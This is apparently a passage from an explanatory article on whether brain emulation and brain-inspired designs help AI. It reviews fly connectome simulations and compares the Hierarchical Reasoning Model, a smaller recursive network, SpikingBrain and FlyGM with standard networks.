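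The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which anyone has come close to an emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu, also a co-author of Zanichelli's, and colleagues used the fly's connectome to build a working model of more than 125,000 neurons, each a simple integrate-and-fire unit. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's probable neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the receiving neuron. A single number scaled all the connection strengths.

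When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons in between would matter for feeding, and how the fly would respond when something touched its antennae. Roughly nine in ten of the predictions that the researchers could compare with experiments on living flies were correct. The model left out neuromodulators, direct electrical links between cells and the shapes of dendrites, so the wiring alone was enough to predict these behaviours fairly well. However, the behaviours depend on short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, and most of the predictions were about whether a neuron responds, not how strongly or when.

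Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from connectomes and trained the 734 unknown parameters until the network could detect movement in videos. Its units then responded much as the corresponding neurons do in living flies, in agreement with 26 earlier studies. Some, for example, responded only to movement in one direction. The researchers had not trained the model on recordings from those neurons. A wiring diagram and a guess about the circuit's purpose were enough to predict much of what its neurons do.

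For larger brains, the main obstacle is lack of data. Recordings and a wiring map from the same animal are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, because several sets of values would produce the same recording. No method has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The researchers say it is unresolved which biological details an emulation needs, and list glial cells, neuromodulators, electrical links and specific proteins among the candidates. They propose to settle this in worms, young zebrafish and flies by measuring everything in the same individuals and finding out what a model can leave out.

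Teams have run simulations of nearly as many simplified neurons as a human brain has, on large clusters of GPUs, but these simulations don't think or talk. Nobody knows a real person's synaptic strengths, so the simulations have the brain's approximate size without what it has learned. This counts against the idea that enough hardware will produce intelligence by itself. The fly models give some support to the functional view, since a few equations on a chip can reproduce part of what living neurons do, but a feeding reflex is far from general intelligence.

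### Brain-inspired designs on equal tasks

If parts of the brain's structure are useful, adding them to an artificial network should make it better than a standard network of the same size. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested dendritic networks and found that they did not learn noticeably more than ordinary networks with the same number of weights, although they needed less communication between units.

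A more famous case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence presented in June 2025. It has two connected modules, one fast and one slow, which its designers modelled on how brain regions work at different rhythms. With only 27 million parameters, it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles by François Chollet in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Much larger language models of the time did worse. The foundation that runs the test measured 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden, then tested which parts of the design mattered. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original model's score. Most of the benefit came from a loop that fed the model's answer back to it for repeated correction.

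That October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the two modules and the biological reasoning behind them. Her single network, with 7 million parameters and the same kind of loop, scored 45%. The two-module design borrowed from the brain had contributed little. But brains also have loops, which standard transformers lack.

Models that use spikes have done less well. In September 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose units communicate through spike-like signals. The group built it from a standard model, Qwen2.5, and it kept about 90% of that model's test performance. It also began answering more than 100 times faster when the input was 4 million tokens long. The speed came largely from a form of attention that needs less computation because it doesn't compare every token with every other, and this form of attention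 also works without spikes. The group emphasised that it had trained the model on less than 2% of the usual amount of data, but that figure excludes the 18 trillion tokens already used to train Qwen2.5.

The clearest success from copying a brain's structure is in controlling a simulated fly's body. A 2026 model called FlyGM, an artificial network laid out according to the fly's connectome, learned this task with less practice and moved the body better than networks with random wiring, standard layered networks, and a version that kept each neuron's number of connections but changed which neurons it connected to. The particular pattern of connections must have helped. It may have helped because evolution shaped it for a body with six legs and two wings, and the result gives no reason to expect the same wiring to help with unrelated tasks such as algebra.

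Taken at face value, these comparisons favour the functional view of what a network can learn and give some support to the weak structural view of how efficiently it learns. But all the networks are much smaller than the leading models, and engineers have spent years tuning chips and software for standard transformers. A brain-inspired design that only matches a transformer under those conditions might do better with hardware and training methods designed for it.
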